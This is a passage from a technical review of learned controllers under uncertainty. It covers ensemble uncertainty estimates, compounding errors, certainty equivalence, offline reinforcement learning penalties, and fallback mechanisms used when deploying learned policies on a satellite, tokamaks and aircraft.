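where d is the distance from the target and s sets the width. Take s = 1 and a predicted state whose mean is 3 from the target. If the prediction is certain, the cost is 0.99. If it has a variance of 4, the expected cost falls to 0.82, because the state might turn out to be close to the target. With the mean exactly on target, the same variance raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55. A quadratic cost would rise by the same amount in both places.

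PILCO therefore favours uncertain states when it predicts poor performance and avoids them when it predicts good performance. It explores early and becomes cautious near the target, although its objective has no explicit term for either behaviour. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* also reports that, when collisions were penalised, PILCO kept well away from obstacles while its model was still uncertain.

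### Uncertainty estimates far from the data

Brainard's policymaker knows Var(b), but a designer using a neural model has to estimate the model's uncertainty from the same data that trained it, and these estimates are least reliable where data are sparse or absent.

Suppose, for example, that a motor's push equals its command up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger command. An engineer takes 100 measurements with commands spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors of 0.1, then fits a straight line through the origin. For a command of 3, the line predicts a push of 3 with a standard error of 0.05. The true push is 1, so the prediction is wrong by almost 40 standard errors. The standard error grows only in proportion to the command, because its calculation assumes that the straight line is correct. Refitting the line to resampled data wouldn't reveal the problem, because every fit would share that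 assumption.

Networks in an ensemble have similar designs and are trained on the same data, so they can make the same mistakes. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on classification tasks. Ensembles did better than most of the other methods on data unlike the training set, but every method's estimates got worse as the data shifted further.

The best recent measurement for control comes from Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They trained an ensemble on HalfCheetah data and compared its disagreement with the accumulated error along 200 imagined runs. The rank correlation was 0.80, so disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worse. But a rank correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size, which matters for a formula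 that subtracts variance from reward. The test also used the same kind of data the ensemble was trained on. Ni and colleagues use disagreement mainly to end an imagined run once the disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the data set.

The quality of the uncertainty estimate has a large effect on the resulting policy. On a set of walking and running tasks, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, one method scored an average of 80.1 with 100 networks, 71.6 with 20, and 65.9 with five. PILCO was tested with two ways of carrying uncertainty forward through the same kind of model. One succeeded about 95% of the time on both the cart and pole and a double pendulum, while the other succeeded about 83% and 80% of the time, respectively. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* attributes the lower rates largely to variances that were too small.

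### Small errors that grow

In the running example, the certainty-equivalent loop shrinks any lean to about 40% of its size at each step. If the controller makes an extra error of size e at every step, the errors add up to at most 1.7e. In a loop that multiplied deviations by 1.05, the same errors would add up to about 2,600e after 100 steps. The designer of a linear controller can tell which case applies from one number, the factor by which the loop multiplies a deviation at each step, but no such number exists for a neural policy acting on an unknown system.

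Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even under very favourable conditions. Their learner has to copy an expert from the expert's states and actions, without trying anything on the real system. The system is stable, so disturbances die out both without control and under the expert's control. The learner's policy must be "simple", meaning that its average action is a smooth function of the current state and any randomness it adds does not depend on the state.

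For some problems of this kind, the learner can copy the expert with a small error ε on the expert's own states, but its error when it runs the system for H steps is at least a constant times

1.05^H × ε

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The first factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. A one-state case with a = 0.9 and b equal to either 1 or −1 conveys part of the idea. The expert for b = 1 uses a gain of 0.9, which removes the lean in one step. On the other system, the same gain makes the lean grow by 80% a step. Doing nothing would be safe on both, since the lean shrinks by 10% a step without control. Simchowitz and colleagues build a larger problem in which a policy that did nothing would visibly fail to copy the expert, so any simple policy that copies well must destabilise one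 of the two systems.

In their simulation of such a system, a network that copied the expert by ordinary regression drifted steadily further off course. Applying no control led to larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and it ended up better than every learned policy. Attenuation would therefore help with this kind of compounding error, but the controller would not do the task. It would not help with a system that is unstable on its own, such as the pole. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues show that on some problems, every method that learns only from demonstrations fails.

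A policy can escape the theorem by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by adding randomness that depends on the state, as diffusion policies do when they generate actions by gradually removing noise. Both methods are common in robotics, and both reduced the drift in the simulation. Ordinary copying also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough to show how the expert recovers from mistakes. A learner that knew the dynamics could rule out policies that destabilise them. The theorem covers offline reinforcement learning from expert data as well as imitation, but not a learner that can practise on the real system.

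Learned models accumulate errors too, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Ni and colleagues found that predicted states stayed bounded for hundreds of steps with layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size, but diverged after about ten steps without it. But a more accurate long prediction doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* reports a training method that kept a robot's predicted motion coherent for 160 steps, while an ordinary model's predictions collapsed, but it found no clear difference between policies trained on the two models.

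### Where certainty equivalence survives

None of this means that nonlinearity alone defeats certainty equivalence. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, study systems of the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), φ) + w(t)

where the engineer knows the function f but not the parameters φ, such as masses and lengths. The controller first runs an exploratory policy to get rough estimates. In each later episode it uses the policy that would be optimal if the latest estimates were exact, then updates them with the new data. It never adds caution or probing after the first phase.

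Once the estimates are close to the true values, their squared error after n episodes is roughly proportional to 1/n, and so is the excess cost of the next episode. The total excess cost over N episodes therefore grows like the logarithm of N. Ignoring constants, that is about 14 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 if the total grew like √N.

This version of certainty equivalence ignores uncertainty about φ but still averages over the noise w. In the landing example it would aim at 0.73. The previous kind of failure, where additive noise changes the best action, therefore doesn't apply to it.

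The theorem has six assumptions:

- The dynamics depend smoothly on the parameters and the input.
- The policy depends smoothly on its own adjustable numbers.
- Costs stay bounded in a suitable average sense, even for parameters slightly off the truth.
- The best policy changes smoothly as the parameter estimates change.
- The exploratory policy produces data that identify the parameters.
- The optimal policy also produces data that identify them.

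The last assumption generally fails even in the linear-quadratic problem if A and B are both unknown, though it holds if the designer knows B. Without the assumption, Wang and colleagues prove only a slower rate.

A neural policy may not satisfy the second and fourth assumptions. Many networks use ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, so the policy is not smooth in its weights. The standard test for the fourth assumption requires a unique best set of weights, with a cost that curves upwards in every direction around it. A neural policy's best weights are never unique, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves every action unchanged.

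These violations may not matter much in practice. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart and pole with five unknown parameters, using a ReLU network as the policy. Over 300 episodes, the policy's cost quickly approached that of a network trained on the true parameters. The total excess cost did not show the predicted logarithmic growth. They attributed this to noisy cost measurements and imperfect training.

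A neural model of the dynamics violates more of the assumptions. Its weights play the role of φ. As before, swapping hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged, so no amount of data can identify the weights, and the fifth and sixth assumptions fail. There may also be no setting of the weights that reproduces the true system. The cart-and-pole policy, by contrast, did well inside a model that had the right equations and nearly correct values for its five parameters.

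Another line of work concerns uncertainty about the state. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, consider a controller that has the optimal policy for a fully visible system and feeds it an estimate of the state. They bound the excess cost in terms of η, the largest expected distance between the estimate and the true state over all possible histories. If a one-unit change in the state changes the step's cost and the next state by at most one unit each, the bound over T steps works out at

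2 T² η

Halving the estimation error halves this bound, whereas halving the parameter errors in a learned linear-quadratic problem reduces the excess cost by a factor of four. The bound can also be very loose. With η = 0.01 and 100 steps it equals 200, which is uninformative if each step costs between 0 and 1, because the total cost then cannot exceed 100.

The proof needs rewards and dynamics that change gradually with the state. A cliff breaks this condition, since two almost identical states on either side of the edge can differ in reward by 11. The proof also needs a policy that is optimal for the fully visible system, which a trained network only approximates. The policy doesn't have to be smooth. Bozkurt and colleagues add that a certainty-equivalent policy will never give up reward to take a measurement, because it already treats its estimate as exact. A policy that occasionally does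 so can perform better.

Kohler (2026), in *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems*, proves a bound for model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead with its current estimates, applies the first input and plans again. The total squared tracking error and violation of the desired limits is at most a constant times the total disturbance, measurement noise and drift in the parameters, plus a term for the initial errors. If the system is stable without control, the bound holds for arbitrarily large but bounded uncertainty. Otherwise the uncertainty must be small and the system must start in a suitable region. One of his two test cases simulates an unstable quadrotor with poorly known parameters flying past obstacles.

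Kohler assumes known equations that are linear in the unknown parameters, and a known range for those parameters. A neural model is linear only in its last-layer weights. His controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, and the guarantee would not automatically carry over to a network trained to imitate its solutions. The state limits are soft, so his controller may exceed them while it learns.

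### Penalties for the unfamiliar

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed data set, with no chance to test it on the real system until training is over. New data can't correct the model, so exploitation is a bigger danger than in the experiments of 2018. The usual defence is pessimism. In MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, the policy trains on a reduced reward:

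penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated uncertainty

The designer chooses λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty is meant to stop the model from predicting profitable outcomes in regions where it has no training data.

The formula resembles Brainard's, where Var(b) u² also penalises uncertainty. But the weight on Brainard's term follows from the expected squared miss, whereas the data don't determine λ. The penalty also falls on unfamiliar actions, whether large or small, so if all the data come from a robot that moves forcefully, it penalises gentle movements.

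To show the effect of λ, we return to the example from the start of this section, with 90 familiar options worth 1 with errors of 0.1, and ten unfamiliar ones with errors of 1. The designer now subtracts λ times the standard deviation of the error from each score. The table gives the chance of picking an unfamiliar option if those options are worth nothing and if they are worth 2.

| λ | Unfamiliar options worth 0 | Unfamiliar options worth 2 |
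|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 15% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 80% |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 23% |

A penalty of 1 or 2 prevents most of the bad choices and few of the good ones, but a penalty of 3 also prevents most of the good ones. The designer can't tell from the scores alone which column applies.

Practice bears this out. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026)

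 reports that MOPO should in theory only ever improve on the policy behind the data, provided that λ and the uncertainty estimates are right. In practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, it often fails to reach expert performance even when the data set contains expert behaviour.

Much of the later work tries to measure uncertainty better. MOPO uses the largest spread that any network in its ensemble predicts for the next state (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), not the disagreement between networks. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) lists successors that count how often similar states and actions occur in the data, measure the distance to the nearest recorded examples, or check whether different models imply different long-run values.

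These changes have improved performance. On twelve standard data sets for simulated walking and running, MOPO averages 70.3 in the comparison by Ni and colleagues. VIPO, a 2025 method that penalises inconsistent value estimates, averages 83.6.

### Averaging over models

The main alternative is to treat the ensemble as a set of plausible worlds and maximise average reward across them, as domain randomisation does with simulators. A policy with memory can then infer which world it is in.

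Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty keeps the policy on that machine forever. Suppose instead that the second machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the player has 100 turns. A player who tries the second machine ten times and then stays with whichever looks better wins about 60 times on average, compared with 50 for a player who never tries it. If the second machine's true rate is 0.2, the player who tries it wins about 3 fewer times than the one who doesn't, and if it is 0.8, about 29 more.

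For robots, their method uses 100 networks and keeps the same one throughout each imagined run. The runs often last hundreds of steps, although the usual practice is to keep them short. The policy's training target combines predicted rewards with an estimate of all later rewards, which tends to be too high. Long runs help by reducing the weight of that estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter stopping rule that made the runs much shorter, the average score on the twelve data sets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

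The method's average score over whole benchmarks was lower than that of the best pessimistic method. In the last two rows, the comparison is with the best pessimistic method that also learns a model.

| Benchmark | Data sets | Averaging over models | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
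| Finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

How well averaging worked depended on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets from poor policies, 5 of 7 medium-quality data sets with reasonably varied behaviour, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality data sets with narrow coverage. This fits the slot-machine case, since exploring helps when the recorded behaviour is bad, and a model trained on narrow data is unreliable outside that data.

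The methods compared above differ in many ways besides pessimism, so Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own method and changed nothing else. Here λ multiplies the uncertainty relative to its average in the data set, and the last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
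| Walking and running, narrower data | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, a small penalty made no difference on the first benchmark, and a large one reduced performance on every benchmark. The test is somewhat biased against pessimism, because the other settings were the best ones for λ = 0 (no penalty). Some individual data sets still showed big gains. On one set of medium-quality data for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The tasks that benefited most each needed a different λ.

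*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result without an uncertainty penalty. Its method averaged 91.2 over 18 data sets, against 88.2 for the strongest method in a comparison that left out VIPO. On the twelve data sets used to test both methods, it averaged 84.0, practically the same as VIPO's 83.6.

Their method is also more pessimistic than it sounds, because it penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. Removing that penalty lowered the score by between 5% and 79%, depending on the data set. The method gives more weight to networks whose predictions agree with its current value estimates. On several HalfCheetah data sets, the average therefore effectively used only one or two of the ten networks, which is close to certainty equivalence with a carefully chosen model. Giving all ten networks equal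 weight lowered the scores, in one case by 68%.

Lin and colleagues also tested a currency-trading task in which the recorded trader did nothing 80% of the time, so a policy that stays close to the data will mostly do nothing. Their method earned more, and more consistently, than MOPO and several other pessimistic methods.

All these scores overstate the methods' performance to some extent. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by running the finished policies in the true environment, and they note that the methods they compared against did the same kind of tuning. A designer who had only a fixed data set would have to choose λ, or decide to do without it, before seeing the policy run.

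## Running a learned controller with a fallback

An operator deciding whether to switch on a learned controller usually has a working controller already and can hand over only part of the job. For example, the learned controller might make only small corrections near the target or run for a few minutes at a time. This restricted deployment needs a fallback, which is another controller or a resting state that the machine switches to when the learned controller leaves its permitted conditions.

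### What the best gain leaves open

The formula for the best gain assumes that a single control law will run the system from start to finish and that the probabilities for a and b are correct. The operator's decision also depends on how good the existing controller is and on the chance that the whole description of the system is wrong.

Suppose an operator has long balanced the pole of the running example (a = 1.1, b = 1) with a gain of 0.3. The long-run cost is 3.03σ² per step, where σ² is the variance of the wind. A learned controller with the optimal gain of 0.703 would lower this to 1.77σ², a reduction of about 1,250σ² over 1,000 steps. If a fall adds 100,000σ² to the cost, the run is worthwhile only if the learned controller's chance of causing a fall is below 1.25%. Much of that chance may come from things that Var(b) leaves out, such as a software bug or a motor that weakens at high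 commands, and lowering the gain slightly does little to guard against them. With a fallback that prevents nine out of ten falls, the operator could accept up to a 12.5% chance that the learned controller would cause a fall without it.

### Switching to a known controller

In *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee*, Lu and Mo (2021) designed a fallback for a controller that learns A and B while it runs. They assume either that the system is stable without control or that a stabilising gain is already known. In the second case, the known gain stays on throughout, and the learned controller only adds a correction. For the pole, the known gain could be 0.3, and a fully trained controller would add 0.403.

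At each step k, the controller updates its estimates and computes the certainty-equivalent gain. It then follows a simple rule:

- If the size of the state or of the learned gain is at least log k, it switches the learned feedback off for ⌊log k⌋ + 1 steps, counting the present one.
- Otherwise, it applies the learned gain in full.

In both cases the controller adds random noise to the input so that it keeps learning, and the best choice is to shrink this noise as k^(−1/4). In Lu and Mo's simulations, constant noise improved the estimates fastest but made performance worse than no control at all.

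At step 100 the threshold is 4.6σ, and a lean beyond it turns the learned feedback off for five steps. Suppose unlucky data have pushed the pole's total gain up to 2.3, so that each step reverses the lean and makes it 20% larger. When the lean passes the threshold, the known gain takes over and, if we ignore wind, cuts the lean to about a third in five steps. The bad gain then takes about seven steps to bring the lean back to the threshold. The pole swings but stays up while the estimates improve.

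The off period has to last several steps because rapid switching between two stable controllers can be unstable. For example, a system might have two state variables, x and y. Under one controller, the next x is twice the current y, and the next y is zero. Under the other, the next y is twice the current x, and the next x is zero. Either controller alone brings both variables to zero within two steps, but alternating between them can double the state at every step.

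Lu and Mo proved that, with probability one, the cost of the policy in use converges to the optimum and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Earlier guarantees for such learning controllers allowed a fixed probability of failure, however long the controller ran. The switching rule also ensures that the policy in use at every step has a finite long-run expected cost, although the state may still become large in a particular run.

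In simulations of a chemical plant with eight states and four inputs, the switched controller converged in all 20 runs, while plain certainty equivalence with the same exploration noise diverged in 7. The switched controller also performed better in the runs where plain certainty equivalence converged. The plant was stable by itself, so switching the feedback off was always safe.

### The small cost of switching

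The extra cost of switching is at most proportional to

t M exp(−c M²)

where M is the threshold, t is the length of the off period and c depends on the system. The table shows how quickly false alarms disappear for the pole once the learned gain is right, ignoring the exploration noise.

| Step | Threshold, in units of σ | Steps in fallback | Chance that the lean exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
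| 10 | 2.3 | 3 | 1 in 29 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7 | 1 in 4 billion |

With the threshold of step 100, the fallback raises the long-run cost by about 0.04%, whereas always using the known gain of 0.3 would raise it by 71%. The switched controller still applies the full certainty-equivalent gain near the target, so it protects the pole without weakening its routine corrections.

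Lu and Mo (2023) proved in *Almost Surely √T Regret Bound for Adaptive LQR* that the fallback in a later version of the method triggers only finitely many times. But the low performance loss from the fallback depends on normally distributed noise. Under such noise, the loss falls faster than exponentially as the threshold rises, but it falls only polynomially if very large disturbances are more common (*Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, 2022). With more frequent large disturbances, an operator has to accept more false alarms or a higher threshold.

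A threshold that keeps rising suits a linear system, which can recover from any state. A real pole, however, may hit the floor at a lean of 5σ. The threshold passes 5σ at about step 150, and from then on the fallback would act only after the pole had fallen. With a real pole, the operator would have to keep the threshold constant, at a lean from which the fallback can still recover.

### When no action is neutral

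How late the fallback can take over depends on how hard it can push. Suppose the largest possible push is 1 in either direction and there is no wind. A full push reduces the lean only if it outweighs the growth in one step, which requires

|x| < b / (a − 1)

The table gives this limit for b = 1. Its last column allows for a learned controller that makes one full push in the wrong direction before the fallback takes over.

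| Growth factor a | Recoverable if the lean is below | Recoverable after one wrong push if the lean was below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

If b might be only 0.5, all these limits halve. Uncertainty about the control coefficient b is then a reason to switch to the fallback earlier, but the fallback still has to apply the largest control input it can.

In the system whose state doubles at every step, the controller cannot recover from even one wrong input, whatever the initial deviation, so a monitor that reacts only after the state has grown will always be too late. The monitor has to check each input before the controller applies it.

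A walking robot has a similar problem. Switching off its motors in mid-stride makes it fall, and a safe stop may take several well-placed steps. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, criticise an earlier method for assuming an emergency stop that works in any state. An unstable aircraft has no such stop either, so its fallback must be able to fly it.

### Checking a plan before committing to it

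The gatekeeper framework checks each plan in advance. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, apply it to nonlinear systems in which the state changes at the rate

f₀(x) + F(x) θ₁ + [g₀(x) + G(x) θ₂] u + w

The engineer knows the functions f₀, F, g₀ and G but not the parameters θ₁ and θ₂. θ₂ multiplies the input, so it acts as an unknown control coefficient.

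The planner first computes a backup trajectory that reaches the goal safely for every plausible parameter value. It surrounds this trajectory with a tube, a region that a tracking controller can keep the robot inside despite the uncertainty. It then generates candidate trajectories of different lengths, each designed to reveal more about the parameters and then rejoin the backup trajectory.

The planner rejects any candidate whose own tube leaves the safe region. It also rejects any that would break the mission's budget:

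cost so far + cost of the backup to the end + extra cost of the candidate ≤ budget

If the cost budget is 110, the robot has already used 40 and the backup would add 60, then a detour that adds another 8 passes and one that adds another 12 fails. From the candidates that remain, the planner commits to the one it expects to reduce uncertainty most, favoring short ones. If none remains, it follows the backup. It then uses the new data to narrow the parameter ranges, recomputes the backup and repeats the process. Because every committed piece ends on a safe path, the robot always has a safe way to continue.

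The guarantee assumes that the disturbance is bounded, a known set contains the true parameters, the state is measured exactly, and the robot stays inside each tube. It also assumes that reducing uncertainty never worsens the backup's objective value.

Naveed and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated quadrotors with unknown air drag. On the first, a six-second exploratory flight narrowed the range of possible values for the drag coefficient by 88%. The mission's cost was 82.5% of the baseline, which was the cost of following the original backup throughout. The second quadrotor had two unknown drag coefficients and flew in a narrow corridor, where the safety check rejected many candidates. The ranges for the two coefficients shrank by 34% and 89%, and the mission's cost was 81.3% of the baseline.

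The baseline never updated its parameter ranges, so these reductions combine the benefits of deliberate exploration and of learning from the flight. Both tests used quadrotors with known control coefficients, although the framework allows for unknown ones. Computing a backup took between 0.1 and 1 second, which may be too slow for a system that can become unsafe within milliseconds.

### A learned controller in orbit

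Restricted deployment is easier on a satellite because a satellite can often safely do nothing. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural policy in simulation to turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, by speeding up or slowing down three reaction wheels, which are small flywheels inside it. They first tested the policy in orbit on 30 October 2025.

The operators set much tighter limits than in the original training. They capped two wheels at 1,000 rpm and the third at 500, compared with 16,400 rpm in training, and later raised these caps to 1,500 and 700. They also limited how quickly the wheels could change speed, and each unsupervised experiment could last at most 15 minutes. A separate program, the Safety Cage, would switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20° per second about any axis. InnoCube would then tumble without active control, but its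 solar panels would still produce enough power.

The first policy had trained without most of these limits and still brought the satellite to within 1° of its target in 114 seconds. Djebko and colleagues then added the limits to the simulator and trained the policy further. In two test series in December, the new policy reached the 1° band in all 13 manoeuvres, while the satellite's standard controller did so in 5 of 13. The comparison somewhat favours the learned policy, because engineers had hand-tuned the standard controller for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was only 17°.

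The Safety Cage never intervened, so these experiments did not test the fallback in a real emergency. The learned policy tended to command the wheels more aggressively than the standard controller. The operators exercised caution through the time limit, the monitor and the caps. A cap on wheel acceleration reduces the largest commands but leaves small corrections unchanged.

### Fusion plasmas and a fighter jet

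In an elongated fusion plasma, any vertical displacement grows exponentially without control. Xing, Ma and colleagues tested a learned policy on a Chinese machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). In a recent series of 251 discharges, 38% had ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical displacement had caused 77% of those disruptions.

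The policy took over from the operational controller for a set time window and then handed control back. It kept the plasma stable within the window in more than ten discharges. For seven of these, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under the operational controller with the first 100 under the policy. Both controllers typically kept the average position error between 1 and 5 mm, and the policy used less voltage in all seven.

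In simulation, the policy used 32% less voltage than a conventional controller, but its error was about twice as large on a measure that gives more weight to late errors. Adding a term that responds to accumulated error raised the voltage by about a quarter and cut the error by 78%.

In one discharge, the policy controlled the plasma for 200 milliseconds and did well for the first 100. The operators' programme then began to reduce the plasma current, which changed how the plasma responded, and its position drifted and oscillated. The plasma also moved a long way after the handover. Xing and colleagues leave this motion out of their assessment, but a fallback has to start from whatever state the learned controller leaves the plasma in.

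Researchers on DIII-D, an American tokamak, have restricted learned controllers in other ways. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), the policy takes over only at 1.5 seconds, after the start-up phase. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy that can run alongside a separate fast controller for vertical position. Operators can switch that controller off during the experiment to test the policy with or without it.

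For aircraft, the fallback may be a pilot. The defence company Helsing (2025) reports that its learned agent Centaur had full control of a Gripen E fighter during air-combat manoeuvres on 28 May and 3 June 2025. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. Helsing gives no figure for how often, if ever, the pilot did so.

Software can take the pilot's place as a backup. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a safety layer on a modified F-16 that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The layer completed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some where the pilot tried to break the limits. The tests used a human pilot, so they show that such a layer can work on a fast aircraft but not how it would handle a learned policy's mistakes. Blending also makes the two meanings of caution harder to separate, because it changes the pilot's input gradually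 instead of switching it off.

### Less data where it matters

A restricted controller collects little data outside its permitted range. The satellite's reaction wheels responded unreliably below about 350 rpm, so the wheel capped at 700 rpm was unreliable over about half its permitted range. The tests therefore produced a lot of data on the speeds where the wheels performed worst and almost none on the high speeds available in training. The tokamak comparison of the two controllers covered only the period before the current fell, so it left out the phase in which the policy had trouble.

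Wendl and colleagues try to learn more without giving up safety. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a conservative policy and limits the total safety cost of each run, such as the cost of hitting obstacles. It uses the new policy's action only if

cost so far + worst plausible future cost under the conservative policy < limit

If the limit on total cost is 10 and the cost so far is 4, an action is acceptable when the remaining cost would be at most 5. If the remaining cost could be 7, the controller switches to the conservative policy. Because the check uses the worst plausible model, it can rule out the best policy at first. New data reduce the uncertainty and let the new policy run in more situations.

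The new policy trains in a learned model, where each simulated run ends when the conservative policy would have to take over. The new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the conservative policy would collect from that point, so training favors avoiding the fallback when the new policy can do better. SOOPER also rewards the new policy for visiting uncertain states during training, although it penalizes uncertainty when it checks safety.

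On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the initial policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout training. Its guarantee requires a safe initial policy and uncertainty estimates that contain the truth. Neural ensembles may not provide such estimates.

### Widening the range in stages

An operator can also widen the range by hand, as InnoCube's operators did with the wheel speeds. Each stage of widening should be small enough that the fallback can handle the worst outcome consistent with the data from the previous stage.

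Suppose a fallback works as long as b is at least 0.5, and engineers know that b changes by at most 0.2 for each extra unit of lean. Tests at leans up to 1 give b = 1 with an error of at most 0.1. At a lean of 3, b is then at least 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the operator can widen the range to 3. If tests there give b = 0.8 with the same error, the next limit is 4. If they give 0.65 at 4, the limit after that is only 4.25. The steps shrink as b approaches 0.5, and the operator never has to try a lean from which the fallback might fail. But this works only if the 0.2 limit is correct. If b drops suddenly at a lean of 2, as it might when a foot starts to slip, the first widening is already too large.

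When no such figure is available, the operator has to count successful runs, which is slow. After ten successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successful runs, and below 0.1% about 3,000. These numbers apply only to independent runs under the same conditions, so runs from an earlier stage count for less when the range widens. A dozen runs may be enough to justify the next stage for a satellite that can tumble safely, but for a plasma or an aircraft, the operator also needs evidence that the fallback can recover from the states the learned controller might leave the system in.
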